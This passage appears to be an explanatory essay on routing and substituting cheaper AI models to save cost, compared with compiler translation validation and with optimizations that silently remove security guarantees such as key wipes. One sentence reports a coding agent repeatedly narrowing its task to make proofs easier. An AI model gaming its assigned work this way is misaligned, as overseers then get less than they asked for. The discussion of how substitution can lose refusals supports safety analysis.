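# Preserving refusal, honesty and accuracy when AI models are routed and substituted to save cost

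## How and why AI services replace one model with another

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (often a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing and then adjusts it to follow instructions, so the same program can answer a question, summarise a contract or write software.

Many such models are on sale, and almost any of them will return some answer to almost any request. They differ in how hard a problem they can solve and how much they cost to run. Developers charge by the token, and they charge more for text the model writes (output) than for text it reads (input). Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, eighty times as much. Price is only a rough guide to ability. *Anthropic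 releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Opus 5.5 scored above the older Fable 5.1 on most published tests, although Fable 5.1 cost 150% more.

This spread gives AI service operators a reason to use more than one model. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes the dilemma: sending every question to a powerful model means overpaying for the simple ones, while sending every question to a small model means failing on the hard ones. Operators usually keep the expensive model for the requests that seem to need it. From here on, the *reference model* is the expensive model whose behaviour the operator wants to keep, and a *substitute* is any cheaper model or set of models that answers in its place.

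### Three forms of substitution

A *router* is a program that reads a request and, before any model runs, picks one to answer it. For example, a travel company's router might send a question about hotel check-in times to a cheap model. It might send the reference model a request from a customer who has missed a connection and whose visa expires tomorrow. Some routers estimate difficulty from crude signs such as the length of the request or the rarity of its words. Others are classifiers trained on records of which models did well on which questions. RouteLLM, a well-known example that Moslem and Kelleher describe, was trained on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. It estimates the probability that a strong model's answer to a request would beat a weak model's, and uses that estimate to choose between the two models.

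A *cascade* arranges models in a sequence, cheapest first. The travel company's cheap model drafts an answer to every question, and a scoring rule then accepts the draft or passes the request to the next model up, a step called *deferral*. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) compares the trade-offs of routers and cascades. A router can choose freely among many models but cannot revise its choice once the answer exists. A conventional cascade can reconsider an answer, but it tries models in a fixed order, and its performance depends heavily on the rule for when to stop.

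*Distillation* replaces the model in advance, so no program has to choose between models while the customer waits. The travel company collects, say, 200,000 answers that the reference model has given its customers and trains a small "student" model to imitate them. It then retires the large "teacher" model and uses the student to answer every question, with no expensive model as a backup for difficult ones.

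Real services combine these designs. A distilled model can be the cheap option behind a router or the first model in a cascade, and Moslem and Kelleher note that production systems often use routing and cascading together.

### What the substitution optimizes

Someone who builds a router or cascade has to say what a good one is. The usual answer is a single quantity to maximize:

λ · quality(R) − cost(R)

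*R* is the rule that assigns requests to models. Quality(*R*) is the average score of the service's answers to a set of test requests under that rule, and cost(*R*) is the average amount the service spends per request. λ (lambda) is the number of dollars the operator would pay for one more unit of quality. When λ is high, nearly all requests go to the reference model, and when it is near zero, nearly all go to the cheapest one.

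Published versions of this formula differ mainly in form. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maximizes (1 − λ) · quality − λ · cost, so its λ is the weight on cost, whereas the λ above is the weight on quality. Dividing this expression by λ gives the formula above, with (1 − λ)/λ as the exchange rate. The paper also explains that the formula comes from the standard mathematical method for getting the most quality out of a fixed budget. Trying every value of λ traces a curve of the best quality available at each level of spending, and the operator picks a point on it. The limit can also be on time instead of money. The router in *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) uses the λ that keeps the service within a set response time.

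Both terms are averages over requests, so the best rule can treat each request separately. With two models, it sends a request to the reference model exactly when

λ · (expected quality of reference − expected quality of substitute) > price of reference − price of substitute

The prices are easy to find, but the expected qualities are predictions that the router can only have learned from requests somebody scored.

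How answers are scored therefore matters. Answer keys are common because a program can check answers against them at little cost. LiteLLM, which makes routing software, publishes a benchmark comparing its own router with Claude Opus 5. In one of its test sets, RouterArena, about 74% of the questions are multiple choice, and the grader looks for the right letter. In another, made up of software bugs, language models compare each answer with the fix the project's programmers adopted. One of the two judges is Claude Opus 5, the model the router is compared with. Other developers use human votes, as RouteLLM's did, or ratings of recorded conversations, as Xue and colleagues do.

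These are reasonable measures of whether an answer is useful, but they reveal little about honesty or refusal. When a multiple-choice exam is graded only on the letter chosen, a model that admits it does not know gets the same zero as one that guesses wrong, so tuning a router on such scores does not favor the model that admits it. Such an exam is also unlikely to contain many requests that a model should refuse.

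Substitution does not always lower quality. Moslem and Kelleher conclude that a well-designed router can beat the best single model in its pool, because models have different strengths. But this conclusion, too, applies only to the quality that researchers measured.

### A worked example

For a request with 2,000 input tokens (a page or two of instructions and the customer's question) and a 500-token answer, the four current Claude models compare as follows at Anthropic's prices.

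| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of this request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.036 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.009 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.00045 |

On Opus 5.5, each request costs 2,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $0.008 for reading and 500 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.010 for writing. A million such requests cost $18,000 on Opus 5.5 and $450 on Haiku 5.5. If a router sends 80% of them to Haiku and the rest to Opus, the bill is $360 + $3,600 = $3,960, a saving of 78% over using Opus alone. A cascade that tries Haiku on every request and defers 20% to Opus costs $450 + $3,600 = $4,050, which is only $90 more because Haiku is so cheap, plus whatever the scoring rule costs to run.

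Now put in an exchange rate. Say the operator values one more correct answer at 50 cents, so λ = $0.50. The price gap between the two models is $0.01755 per request. On an easy question the router predicts that Opus is right 95% of the time and Haiku 93%. The gain is worth 0.02 × $0.50 = $0.01, less than the gap, and Haiku gets the request. On a hard question the predictions are 90% and 50%, the gain is worth $0.20, and Opus gets it. (The percentages are invented; the prices are real.)

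In a long conversation, switching to a model with a lower list price can cost more, because a provider can cache the text a model has already read and charge much less to read it again. If Opus 5.5 has already read 50,000 tokens of a conversation, Anthropic charges $0.01 for it to read them again from the cache. Sonnet 5.5 has half the list price but would have to read them fresh, for $0.10. Xue and colleagues built their router around this effect, and they show a case in which switching to the nominally cheaper model raises the bill. The choice of model can therefore depend on what the service has in its cache as well as on what the customer asked, so two people who type the same sentence may get answers from different models.

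### Routing in 2026

On September 30, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, announced Auto Router, which picks a model for each request (*Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router*, 2026). A classifier rates the request's complexity, and the router weighs expected quality against token cost. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports that the classifier also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

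Many customers would accept that trade-off, but the figure is a net one. A gap of ten successes per hundred tasks could mean that the router failed ten tasks that Opus would have completed, or that it failed twenty of those and completed ten others that Opus would have failed. The average does not distinguish between these cases or show what kind of failures occurred. The inclusion of "stakes" suggests that Cloudflare wants to keep consequential requests away from weak models. InfoQ reports that practitioners doubt how well this works in a long session with an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps). The doubt seems fair, because a late step such as "yes, delete them" can look trivial when the program classifying it lacks the earlier context that shows what "them" refers to.

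Cloudflare also uses routing internally, in its automated code reviewer. The company's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) attributes the saving on the reviewer to caching and routing together.

Microsoft sells a similar service to its cloud customers. As Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* described it in November 2026, the router first discards models that cannot handle the request, for example because they do not accept images. It then estimates how well each remaining model would answer and picks one according to a setting for quality, cost or a balance of the two. The pool holds more than 40 models from several developers, and each response includes the name of the model that wrote it.

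The largest marketplace for models is OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many providers through one connection. In August 2026 OpenRouter (2026) put its traffic at more than 10 trillion tokens a day, across more than 400 models and over 10 million developers and companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 250 trillion tokens for the last full week of November. Not all of this traffic is routed automatically, since customers can name the model they want, but the figures show how readily customers move to cheaper models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which usually cost less, handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Agents sent 79% of tokens by November. Microsoft points out that one agent task can involve dozens of calls to a model, many of them routine, which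 makes agents a natural place to save money. A substitute model may therefore write many intermediate answers that no person reads.

There is less evidence from the large AI laboratories. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reported that Stripe, a payments company, had agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion, and that Meta was said to be developing a competitor called Switchboard, which it might use to lower its own AI costs. At the leading laboratories, Mills found model pickers, which are menus where users choose a model or a level of effort by hand. Users can therefore see when the model changes, which they may not be able to do with an automatic router. According to Mills, the priorities that companies can set in a router include cost, speed, performance and trust in a provider's handling of data.

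### Refusal, honesty and accuracy

People who use a reference model rely on its refusal, honesty and accuracy as well as its test scores. *Refusal* means declining requests the system should not fulfil, such as help making a weapon, while still answering harmless ones. *Honesty* means not asserting what the model has no grounds for, which includes admitting when it does not know. *Accuracy* means getting the facts right. Test scores partly measure accuracy, but only on the kinds of question in the test set.

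The worked example shows how such a property can be lost without anyone choosing to give it up. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 800,000 requests sent to Haiku is one that Opus would refuse and Haiku would fulfil. That makes 800 harmful answers. If the quality score counts each as a failure and the router can identify such requests in advance, it will send them to Opus, because the 50-cent penalty for a failure is far more than the difference in price. If the router can't identify them, the objective still favours the cheaper model, because the $400 loss is smaller than the $14,040 saving. If the test set contained no such requests, the loss isn't counted at all.

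This raises the question of what happens to refusal, honesty and accuracy on requests that the objective never scored, and how anyone could check. Compiler developers have faced a similar problem for decades. Compilers translate source code into machine instructions and routinely replace slow code with faster code, so their developers have had to work out how to tell whether the faster version still does what the original did.

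## Translation validation: checking each optimization after it is made

An optimizing compiler can speed up a program in many ways. If the source code (the version programmers write) multiplies 60 × 60 × 24 inside a loop that runs a million times, the compiler can calculate 86,400 once and store it. It can also delete a calculation whose result the program never uses, or replace a division by eight with a faster shift of the binary digits.

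The rewriting happens in steps called passes. LLVM, an open-source compiler for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages, first translates programs into one intermediate language, and many of its passes then rewrite this intermediate code. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) puts LLVM at about 2.6 million lines of C++, and code of that size contains mistakes. Some make the compiler crash, which a programmer will notice. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) considers it much worse when a compiler silently produces a wrong executable from a correct program. An operator who swaps in a cheaper language model runs a similar risk, because the service keeps returning answers that look normal.

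### Proving the compiler or checking its output

One remedy is to prove once that the compiler is correct for every program it accepts. Leroy's CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, has such a proof, and a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) has verified every step.

Proving the compiler correct gives a strong guarantee, but the proof takes a lot of work to maintain. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman objected in *Translation Validation* (1998) that even a minor revision of the compiler means redoing the proof, which tends to freeze the design. In *VOC* (2003), Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues thought it infeasible to verify an optimizing compiler like any other large program, because such compilers are big, keep changing and may be proprietary. CompCert later showed that this was possible for a compiler with a modest set of optimizations.

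Pnueli and colleagues proposed *translation validation*, in which a separate program, the *validator*, checks after each run of the compiler that the output is a faithful translation of the source. The check does not depend on how the compiler produced the output, so developers can change the compiler freely. Their validator had two parts. A complicated analyzer looked for a proof that the output implemented the source, and produced a counterexample if it found a mismatch. A very simple checker then examined the proof and made the final decision. The idea was that people would need to trust only the checker, which was short enough to verify almost by reading it.

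They tried this on a translator from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, to C. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied translation validation to GCC, a widely used C compiler with many optimizations. Necula's validator compared the program before and after each pass and inferred what the pass had probably done. It accepted the change if both versions made the same function calls and returns, with the same arguments and the same contents of memory. The validator had about 10,500 lines of code, roughly the size of a single GCC pass, and Necula ran it while compiling GCC itself and the Linux kernel.

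Validating a pass took about four times as long as running it. The validator also sometimes rejected correct changes, and a person has to investigate every alarm. These false alarms were rare for most optimizations, but for some they occurred in about 10% of functions. On a 100-line program that triggered a known GCC bug, the validator raised one alarm for the bug and three false ones.

Some of those false alarms arose because the validator had to guess what the optimizer had done. In *credible compilation*, which Rinard (1999) proposed in *Credible Compilers*, the compiler generates a proof with each transformed program that it correctly implements the input. In Rinard and Marinov's design, described in *Credible Compilation with Pointers*, every component of the compiler supplies a proof for its own transformation. The compiler doesn't have to be free of bugs, because a sound checker will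 reject a false proof. However, someone has to modify the compiler to write the proofs, as Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) did for parts of LLVM.

### What counts as faithful

All of these methods need a definition of a faithful translation. The obvious candidate, that both programs behave identically, is too strict. Leroy starts from the *observable* behaviours of a program, meaning whether it finishes and what input and output it performs on the way. C often lets the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate the parts of an expression, so one source program can have several permitted behaviours. The compiled program has only the one that the compiler chose. The requirement is therefore one-way:

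for every behaviour B, if the compiled program can do B, then the source program can do B

This relation is called *refinement*. The new version may do less than the original permits, but never anything that the original forbids.

Leroy also relaxes the requirement to allow for *undefined behaviour*, where the language definition doesn't specify what an operation, such as dividing by zero, will do. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the original may crash while an optimized version without the division runs normally. Few people would call that a miscompilation, so the requirement covers only source programs that cannot go wrong in this way.

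LLVM grants the exemption input by input, and it has an intermediate category. When an addition overflows, for example, LLVM can mark the result as *poison*, a bad value that spreads through later arithmetic and does harm only when the program relies on it, say to decide which branch to take. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the resulting definition in three cases. For every input:

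- If the original has undefined behaviour, the new version may do anything.
- If the original returns poison, the new version may return any value, including poison, but must not have undefined behaviour.
- If the original returns an ordinary value, the new version must return the same value and must not have undefined behaviour.

Leroy also considers a looser standard, under which the compiled program only has to meet the same specification as the source. Suppose the specification is "print a prime number". If the source prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11, the compiler has met the specification but violated refinement. The looser standard gives the compiler more freedom, but it ties correctness to one application's specification, and changing that specification can mean redoing the proof. Language models can word an acceptable answer in many ways, so some version of the looser standard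 is hard to avoid for them.

### A legal and an illegal change

Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1* illustrates refinement with two functions on 16-bit integers. The first, *f*, divides x by y. The second, *g*, does the same, except that it returns 8888 when y is zero.

| Input | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| x = 12, y = 4 | 3 | 3 |
| x = 12, y = 0 | undefined | 8888 |

A compiler may replace *f* with *g* because they return the same result wherever *f*'s result is defined, and where it is undefined, any result is acceptable, including 8888. The compiler may not replace *g* with *f*, because a program that relies on getting 8888 would then have undefined behaviour.

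Ordinary compilation has many such one-way steps. C guarantees the result of adding two integers only if it lies within a range that may be as narrow as −32,767 to 32,767. LLVM's intermediate code typically widens the range to about ±2.1 billion, and the processor gives a definite result even outside that range. Each step defines the result in more cases, and Lopes and Regehr point out that reversing these steps would be an error.

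### How Alive2 checks a change

Alive2 is a validator for LLVM that applies this definition automatically. It takes two versions of a function and translates each into formulas that describe, for every possible input, whether the function has undefined behaviour, what it returns and what it leaves in memory. For the division example the formulas amount to this (leaving aside −32,768 ÷ −1, which overflows in both functions):

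*f*: undefined if y = 0; otherwise returns x ÷ y

*g*: always defined; returns 8888 if y = 0, otherwise x ÷ y

Alive2 then searches for a violation, meaning values of x and y for which the original is defined and the new version either is undefined or returns something else. It uses Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that takes a formula with unknowns and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. In practice, Alive2 splits this search into smaller checks for undefined behaviour, poison, returned values and memory, which are easier to solve and give clearer error messages.

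For the change from *f* to *g*, *f* is defined only when y is not zero, and then both functions return x ÷ y. No violation exists, so Alive2 reports that the transformation seems to be correct. For the change from *g* to *f*, the solver finds y = 0, and Alive2 prints that input as a counterexample. The solver covers all of the more than four billion pairs of 16-bit integers without trying them one by one.

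Sometimes the solver runs out of time or memory before it reaches an answer. Lopes and Regehr name floating-point arithmetic, division of wide integers and complicated memory operations as common causes. Waiting longer helps little. When Lopes and colleagues raised the time limit from one minute to five on a set of real programs, the number of changes proved correct grew by less than 5%.

A loop might run any number of times, so Alive2 copies its body a fixed number of times and ignores executions that would continue beyond that. It can miss errors that appear only on later rounds. Some optimizations need a high limit; for example, if a pass packs 32 rounds of the old loop into one round of the new one, Alive2 has to copy the old loop 64 times to cover two rounds of the new one. But higher limits produce larger formulas and more timeouts, and in tests by Lopes and colleagues, the number of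 functions proved correct fell as the limit rose.

Lopes and colleagues accepted such gaps because they wanted no false alarms, as they needed LLVM's developers to act on the reports. They argue that a tool that ignored undefined behaviour would raise too many false alarms to be practical. When Alive2 encounters an unsupported instruction, it assumes that the instruction could do anything. If a counterexample depends on that assumption, Alive2 lists the unsupported feature instead of reporting a bug.

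In a test of how many bugs this policy misses, Alive2 found 29 of 36 known LLVM bugs chosen at random. It missed five because it assumes that a called function leaves certain local variables unchanged, one because the program contained an infinite loop, and one because the error appears only after about 65,000 rounds of a loop.

A validator that decides whether to release a result needs the opposite policy. Leroy requires it to reject any translation it cannot establish is faithful, even though it will then reject some faithful ones. The same tool can be used to find bugs or to approve releases, depending on whether its users treat a timeout as "no bug found" or as "not approved".

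### What Alive2 found

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite, which includes about 36,000 functions that test transformations of the intermediate code. LLVM already passed these tests, but Alive2 flagged 121 violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail when an outside tool is present. The team reported 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 of them by publication.

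The tests had missed these bugs because most check the output only roughly. A test of the division-by-eight trick might confirm that the result contains a shift instruction, but not that the program still computes the same numbers. A multiple-choice benchmark for a router has a similar weakness because it checks only one feature of an answer.

One of the bugs arose when LLVM sped up the sum of four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, by computing a + c and b + d at the same time and then adding the results. The order mattered, as it would not in ordinary arithmetic, because the additions carried a flag that turns any overflow into poison, and these 8-bit numbers can only lie between −128 and 127. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, the running totals from left to right are 0, 100 and 0, which all fit. In the new order, a + c is 200, which overflows, so the function returns poison instead of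 0. The developers fixed the bug by removing the flag from the new version. With the flag gone, a + c wraps around to −56 and b + d to 56, and the sum is 0.

In other cases the two sides disagreed about what the intermediate language meant. Its definition, an English document called the Language Reference, was vague about how the `select` instruction, which picks one of two values, should treat poison. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible readings, several of them in use in different parts of LLVM. Code that was correct under one reading was wrong under another, and real programs had been miscompiled as a result. A validator cannot decide which reading is right, so the team took the question to LLVM's developers, who had to agree on a meaning first. The work led to eight corrections to the Language Reference. The team wrote five and contributed advice or ideas to the other three.

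Coverage was much lower on complete applications. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs, including the database SQLite, and compared about 24,400 pairs of functions that an optimization had changed. Alive2 proved 5,364 of the changes correct (22%) and found 84 violations. It ran out of time or memory on about 5,900 pairs, and about 12,800 contained features it did not yet support.

### An untrusted optimizer with a trusted validator

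Alive2's verdicts also depend on the solver. While developing the tool, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3 that could make it give wrong answers. Leroy deals with this problem by requiring a *verified validator*, one that comes with a machine-checked proof of the following statement:

for every source S and output C, if Validate(S, C) = true, then C is faithful to S

Now take any optimizer, however unreliable, and wrap it in this procedure:

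1. Run the optimizer on S to get C.
2. If Validate(S, C) = true, use C.
3. Otherwise, discard C and use S unchanged.

Leroy proved that the combination counts as a verified compiler, with guarantees as strong as if someone had proved the optimizer itself correct. If the procedure uses C, the validator's proof guarantees that C is faithful, and if it uses S, the program is unchanged, so a bad optimizer can waste time or leave the program slow but cannot make it wrong.

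The theorem requires a proof about the validator that holds for every pair of programs, and that proof needs an exact mathematical definition of what programs in each language do. The validator must also run on every output. Returning the source after a failed check works only if source and output are in the same language, as they usually are in an optimization pass. When a compiler translates C into machine code, the processor cannot run the original, so the only safe response is an error message. The guarantee covers only the behaviours that the definition of faithfulness compares.

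The theorem also does not guarantee that the result will be useful. A validator that rejects every optimization satisfies it, but the program never gets any faster. Leroy makes the same point about a compiler that always reports an error, and leaves how often a compiler succeeds to ordinary testing. The approach also saves work only if the validator is simpler than the optimizer. Leroy found it most effective for advanced optimizations. In the 2009 version of CompCert, he proved most passes correct directly and used verified validators for a few auxiliary steps, such as deciding which variables should share a processor register.

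A cascade of language models is structured like translation validation. The cheap model corresponds to the optimizer, the scoring rule to the validator, and the reference model to the source program. But nobody has an exact definition of what the reference model does, so nobody can prove a scoring rule correct against it. A compiler's validator also approves a program once for all inputs, whereas a cascade has to judge every answer separately and pay for the reference model each time it rejects one.

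### Language models that write the proofs

In 2026 several groups used language models as the untrusted component that writes the proofs. All three projects below use Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks each proof. The model can make any number of mistakes, because only a proof that passes the kernel's check is accepted.

Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which validates changes to LLVM code. An ordinary program first writes a theorem stating that the new version refines the old one, then outlines a proof. It fills in the routine cases, such as inputs on which the old version is undefined, and leaves gaps for GPT-5.5 to try to fill. In parallel, GPT-5.5 proposes counterexamples, and another ordinary program turns a successful one into a proof that the change is invalid. Trivet rejects any proof that leaves a gap or alters the theorem.

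Trivet proved all 74 valid transformations correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. It succeeded on ten valid transformations for which Alive2 had no answer after two hours. One simple case was the rule that dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Alive2 timed out on this rule for 32-bit numbers, while Trivet took under six minutes. Liao and colleagues explain that the solver breaks arithmetic down into operations on single bits, which hides the algebra, whereas the model can reason with the algebra directly. Trivet can also prove a rule for integers of every width at once, and for any number of loop iterations.

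Alive2 is still the better choice for easy cases. It validated 15 of them in under a second each, while Trivet took about eight minutes on average. Trivet also handles only integer operations and a narrow class of loops. The outline cut the average cost of loop-free proofs from $13.23 to $1.47, counting only proofs that the model could also complete without it.

The one change that Trivet failed to refute replaced a loop that adds x to zero n times with the product x × n. The change is incorrect because, when n is zero and x is poison, the loop returns 0 without using x, while the multiplication returns poison. The model did not find this case in its five attempts.

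*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) compares how long it takes to develop a trustworthy compiler in two ways. Under Rinard's supervision, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the same three optimizations twice, once with certificates for a verified checker to examine and once with a full proof of each optimization. Writing the optimization that removes unreachable code took the agent 18 minutes with certificates and almost six hours with a full proof. Across the three optimizations, the full proofs took roughly 8 to 20 times as long, or about four times as long if the certificate time includes improving the checker, which at first rejected some correct certificates. The agent also kept trying to narrow the fully proved optimizations to make them easier to prove, for example by overwriting unreachable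 instructions with "halt" instead of removing them.

Checking also adds time to each compilation. In Rinard's benchmarks, it took longer than optimizing and writing the certificate together. On small programs, this often made the certificate version slower overall than the fully proved one. But on the program that took longest to compile, the fully proved version of one optimization took almost ten times as long as optimizing, certifying and checking combined, because the agent had chosen slower algorithms that were easier to reason about.

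Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, verified compiled smart contracts without any assistance from the compiler. Smart contracts are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that often control large sums and that nobody can alter once they are deployed. Language-model agents proved that the compiled code of 35 contracts in real use refines a readable specification, whichever compiler produced it. For the nine contracts with detailed records, each proof took between six and 35 hours. When one contract's source code changed, an agent repaired the proof in under two hours, compared with 18 for the original. If repairs stay this quick, the old objection that proofs make a design hard to change becomes much weaker.

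These proofs compare the final state of the accounts and the data that a contract returns, but not the fees for running it or the events it records in the public log. Compiled code that moved the right amount of money but never logged the transfer could therefore still pass. In ordinary compilers, an omission of this kind can remove a security protection.

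## How a correct optimization can remove a security guarantee

A program that handles a password or an encryption key should not leave it in memory afterwards, because an attacker who exploits a bug elsewhere in the program may be able to read it. Careful programmers therefore overwrite the secret as soon as they have finished with it:

```
void sign_in() {
    int key = read_key();
    use(key);
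    key = 0;      // wipe the key
}
```

The last line wipes `key`, and nothing reads `key` afterward. Compiler developers call a write whose value is never read a *dead store*. An optimization called *dead store elimination* deletes these writes to save time. Here it deletes the wipe, so the key stays in memory.

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) opens with an example of this kind. A *correctness-security gap* arises when a sound optimization, implemented without bugs, preserves what a program computes but breaks a security guarantee in its source code. Researchers have proved dead store elimination correct by several methods, and GCC applies it by default whenever optimization is on.

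### Why the proof still holds

Refinement compares only observable behavior, which does not include what is left in memory. Both versions of `sign_in` read the same key, use it in the same way and return. The new version therefore adds no observable behavior, and a validator that relies on this definition will accept the deletion.

D'Silva and colleagues describe such a proof as a game between a security analyst and a compiler writer. The analyst runs the optimized program to some observable state, and the writer must find a run of the original that produces the same observation. If only the arguments and results of function calls are observable, the writer always succeeds, because the wipe affects neither. If leftover memory is also observable, the analyst can stop just after `sign_in` returns, when the optimized program's memory still contains the key. The writer can't match that observation,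 because the original program has already replaced the key with a zero.

D'Silva and colleagues argue that a correct optimization can remove a security guarantee because correctness proofs model the program but not the machine it runs on. The C standard describes an idealized machine on which a function's local variables cease to exist when it returns. A real computer usually just moves a pointer, and the old values stay in memory until something overwrites them. The idealized machine also has no clock and uses no power. They conclude that existing proof techniques would work for security with a more detailed model of the machine, such as one that records the time at each step. Someone would then have to specify how every statement in the language affects that machine, which they admit is tedious.

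### Leftover data, deleted checks and timing

Dead store elimination is one of several optimizations that can make secret data persist. Another is inlining, in which the compiler copies a function's body into the function that calls it. The inlined function's secret variables may then stay in memory for as long as the calling function runs.

Undefined behaviour causes a different kind of weakness. Suppose a program reserves memory for *n* four-byte numbers. It computes 4 × *n* and stops if the result is smaller than *n*, which would mean the multiplication had overflowed. On a typical machine with 32-bit integers, if *n* is 1,073,741,825, the result wraps around to 4 and the check catches the overflow. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may assume it never happens and delete the check. The program then reserves space for one number but treats it as space for over a billion.

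An optimization can also open a *side channel*, which leaks information through something other than the program's output, such as its running time. In one example from D'Silva and colleagues, a programmer makes both branches of a function do three multiplications and three additions, so that timing does not reveal which branch ran. In one branch the three calculations are identical, so the compiler does the calculation once and multiplies the result by three. That branch is now faster, so an attacker with a good clock can tell which branch ran.

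*Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, examined 4,827 bug reports and Linux kernel patches and found 122 security bugs that compilers had introduced without violating any language specification. In 60 of them, the compiler had deleted security-related code because it assumed something about the program, such as that it contained no undefined behaviour. Another 21 exposed sensitive data, and five broke timing guarantees. Compiler developers usually mark such reports "INVALID" because their bug trackers are for correctness errors.

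*CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection, contains 280 confirmed cases, only eight of which mainly concern the handling of sensitive data. It also includes ordinary compiler bugs, and the researchers selected candidates by keyword and with a language model, so the counts do not show how common each type is. They do suggest that the wiped key is a clear but atypical example of the problem.

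### Making the optimization secure

Deng and Namjoshi, in *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, looked for a form of dead store elimination that creates no new leaks. By their definition, a program leaks if two runs with the same public input but different secrets produce different outputs, or finish with different values in the program's variables. The two secrets and the public input then form a *leaky triple*. An optimization is secure if it adds none:

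leaky triples of the new program ⊆ leaky triples of the original program

The original `sign_in` finishes with `key` equal to zero, whatever key it read. The optimized version finishes with `key` holding the key it read, so any two different keys now form a leaky triple. Like refinement, this standard is relative, so leaks already in the original may remain.

Deng and Namjoshi prove that translation validation cannot be extended to detect new leaks in general, even for dead store elimination, whose correctness is easy to check. Suppose we add two lines to the end of any program *Y*, one that copies a secret into a visible variable and one that sets that variable to zero. If *Y* finishes, deleting the second line exposes the secret. If *Y* runs forever, the program never reaches the added lines and nothing leaks. A perfect leak checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given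 program finishes, which is known to be impossible.

They restrict the optimization instead. Their algorithm first works out which variables might depend on a secret, a technique called taint analysis. It then deletes a dead store only in one of these situations:

- Every path from the store to the end of the program passes through another assignment to the same variable.
- The variable holds nothing secret just before the store or at the end of the program.
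- The variable holds nothing secret just before the store, every run that finishes passes through the store, and nothing assigns to the variable afterwards.

The wipe in `sign_in` meets none of these conditions, so it stays. If the next line were `key = 5`, the algorithm could delete `key = 0`, because the 5 would overwrite the secret anyway. C programmers can already protect a wipe by declaring the variable `volatile`, but this also preserves redundant assignments, and it helps only those who know about the problem. The algorithm keeps some stores that it could safely delete, and it does not protect against timing attacks.

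For some other optimizations, security follows from correctness. Deng and Namjoshi define a stricter form of refinement, under which if two runs of the new program finish with different visible values, the corresponding runs of the original must also do so. The usual correctness proof establishes this if every variable in the new program has a counterpart with the same value in the original. Replacing a variable with its known constant value and unrolling a loop both meet this condition.

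Dead store elimination fails it, and so does *static single assignment*, a rewriting step that modern compilers rely on heavily. This step gives each assignment its own variable, so `key` becomes `key1` and `key2`. The wipe then sets `key2` to zero and leaves the secret in `key1`. Deng and Namjoshi later described a way to block such leaks.

### The same gap in model substitution

Some ways of cutting the cost of an AI service resemble the safe optimizations. Caching text that a model has already read should, in principle, leave its answers unchanged. Replacing the model offers no such assurance, and an argument parallel to the compiler case runs as follows:

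1. An optimizer keeps only what its objective measures.
2. Refusals of rare harmful requests add almost nothing to measured quality.
3. Cheaper models differ from the reference model in how they refuse.
4. Tuning for cost can therefore remove refusals without any measured loss.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, come closest to making this argument. They object that existing routers rank models by a single quality metric, even though a good response is a refusal when the request is harmful and a useful answer when it is ordinary. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) makes the more general point that developers who optimize models to run on local devices typically evaluate efficiency and security separately. Because Zhang and colleagues do not mention compilers and D'Silva and colleagues wrote only about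 them, the parallel is an inference from the two bodies of work, and each premise needs its own support.

The parallel is also loose. Dead store elimination has been proved to preserve everything the definition of correctness covers, whereas the only evidence for a router is its average score on a set of test requests.

### What an optimizer does with the things it ignores

Premise 1 fits how researchers report results. *LLMRank* (2025), for example, evaluates its router by average correctness and total cost. But the premise is too strong as stated, because a property can be preserved even if nobody measures it.

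Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this under specific conditions. In their model, people care about several attributes that all draw on a limited resource, but the objective includes only some of them. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed resource to improve an included attribute, and get a better score.

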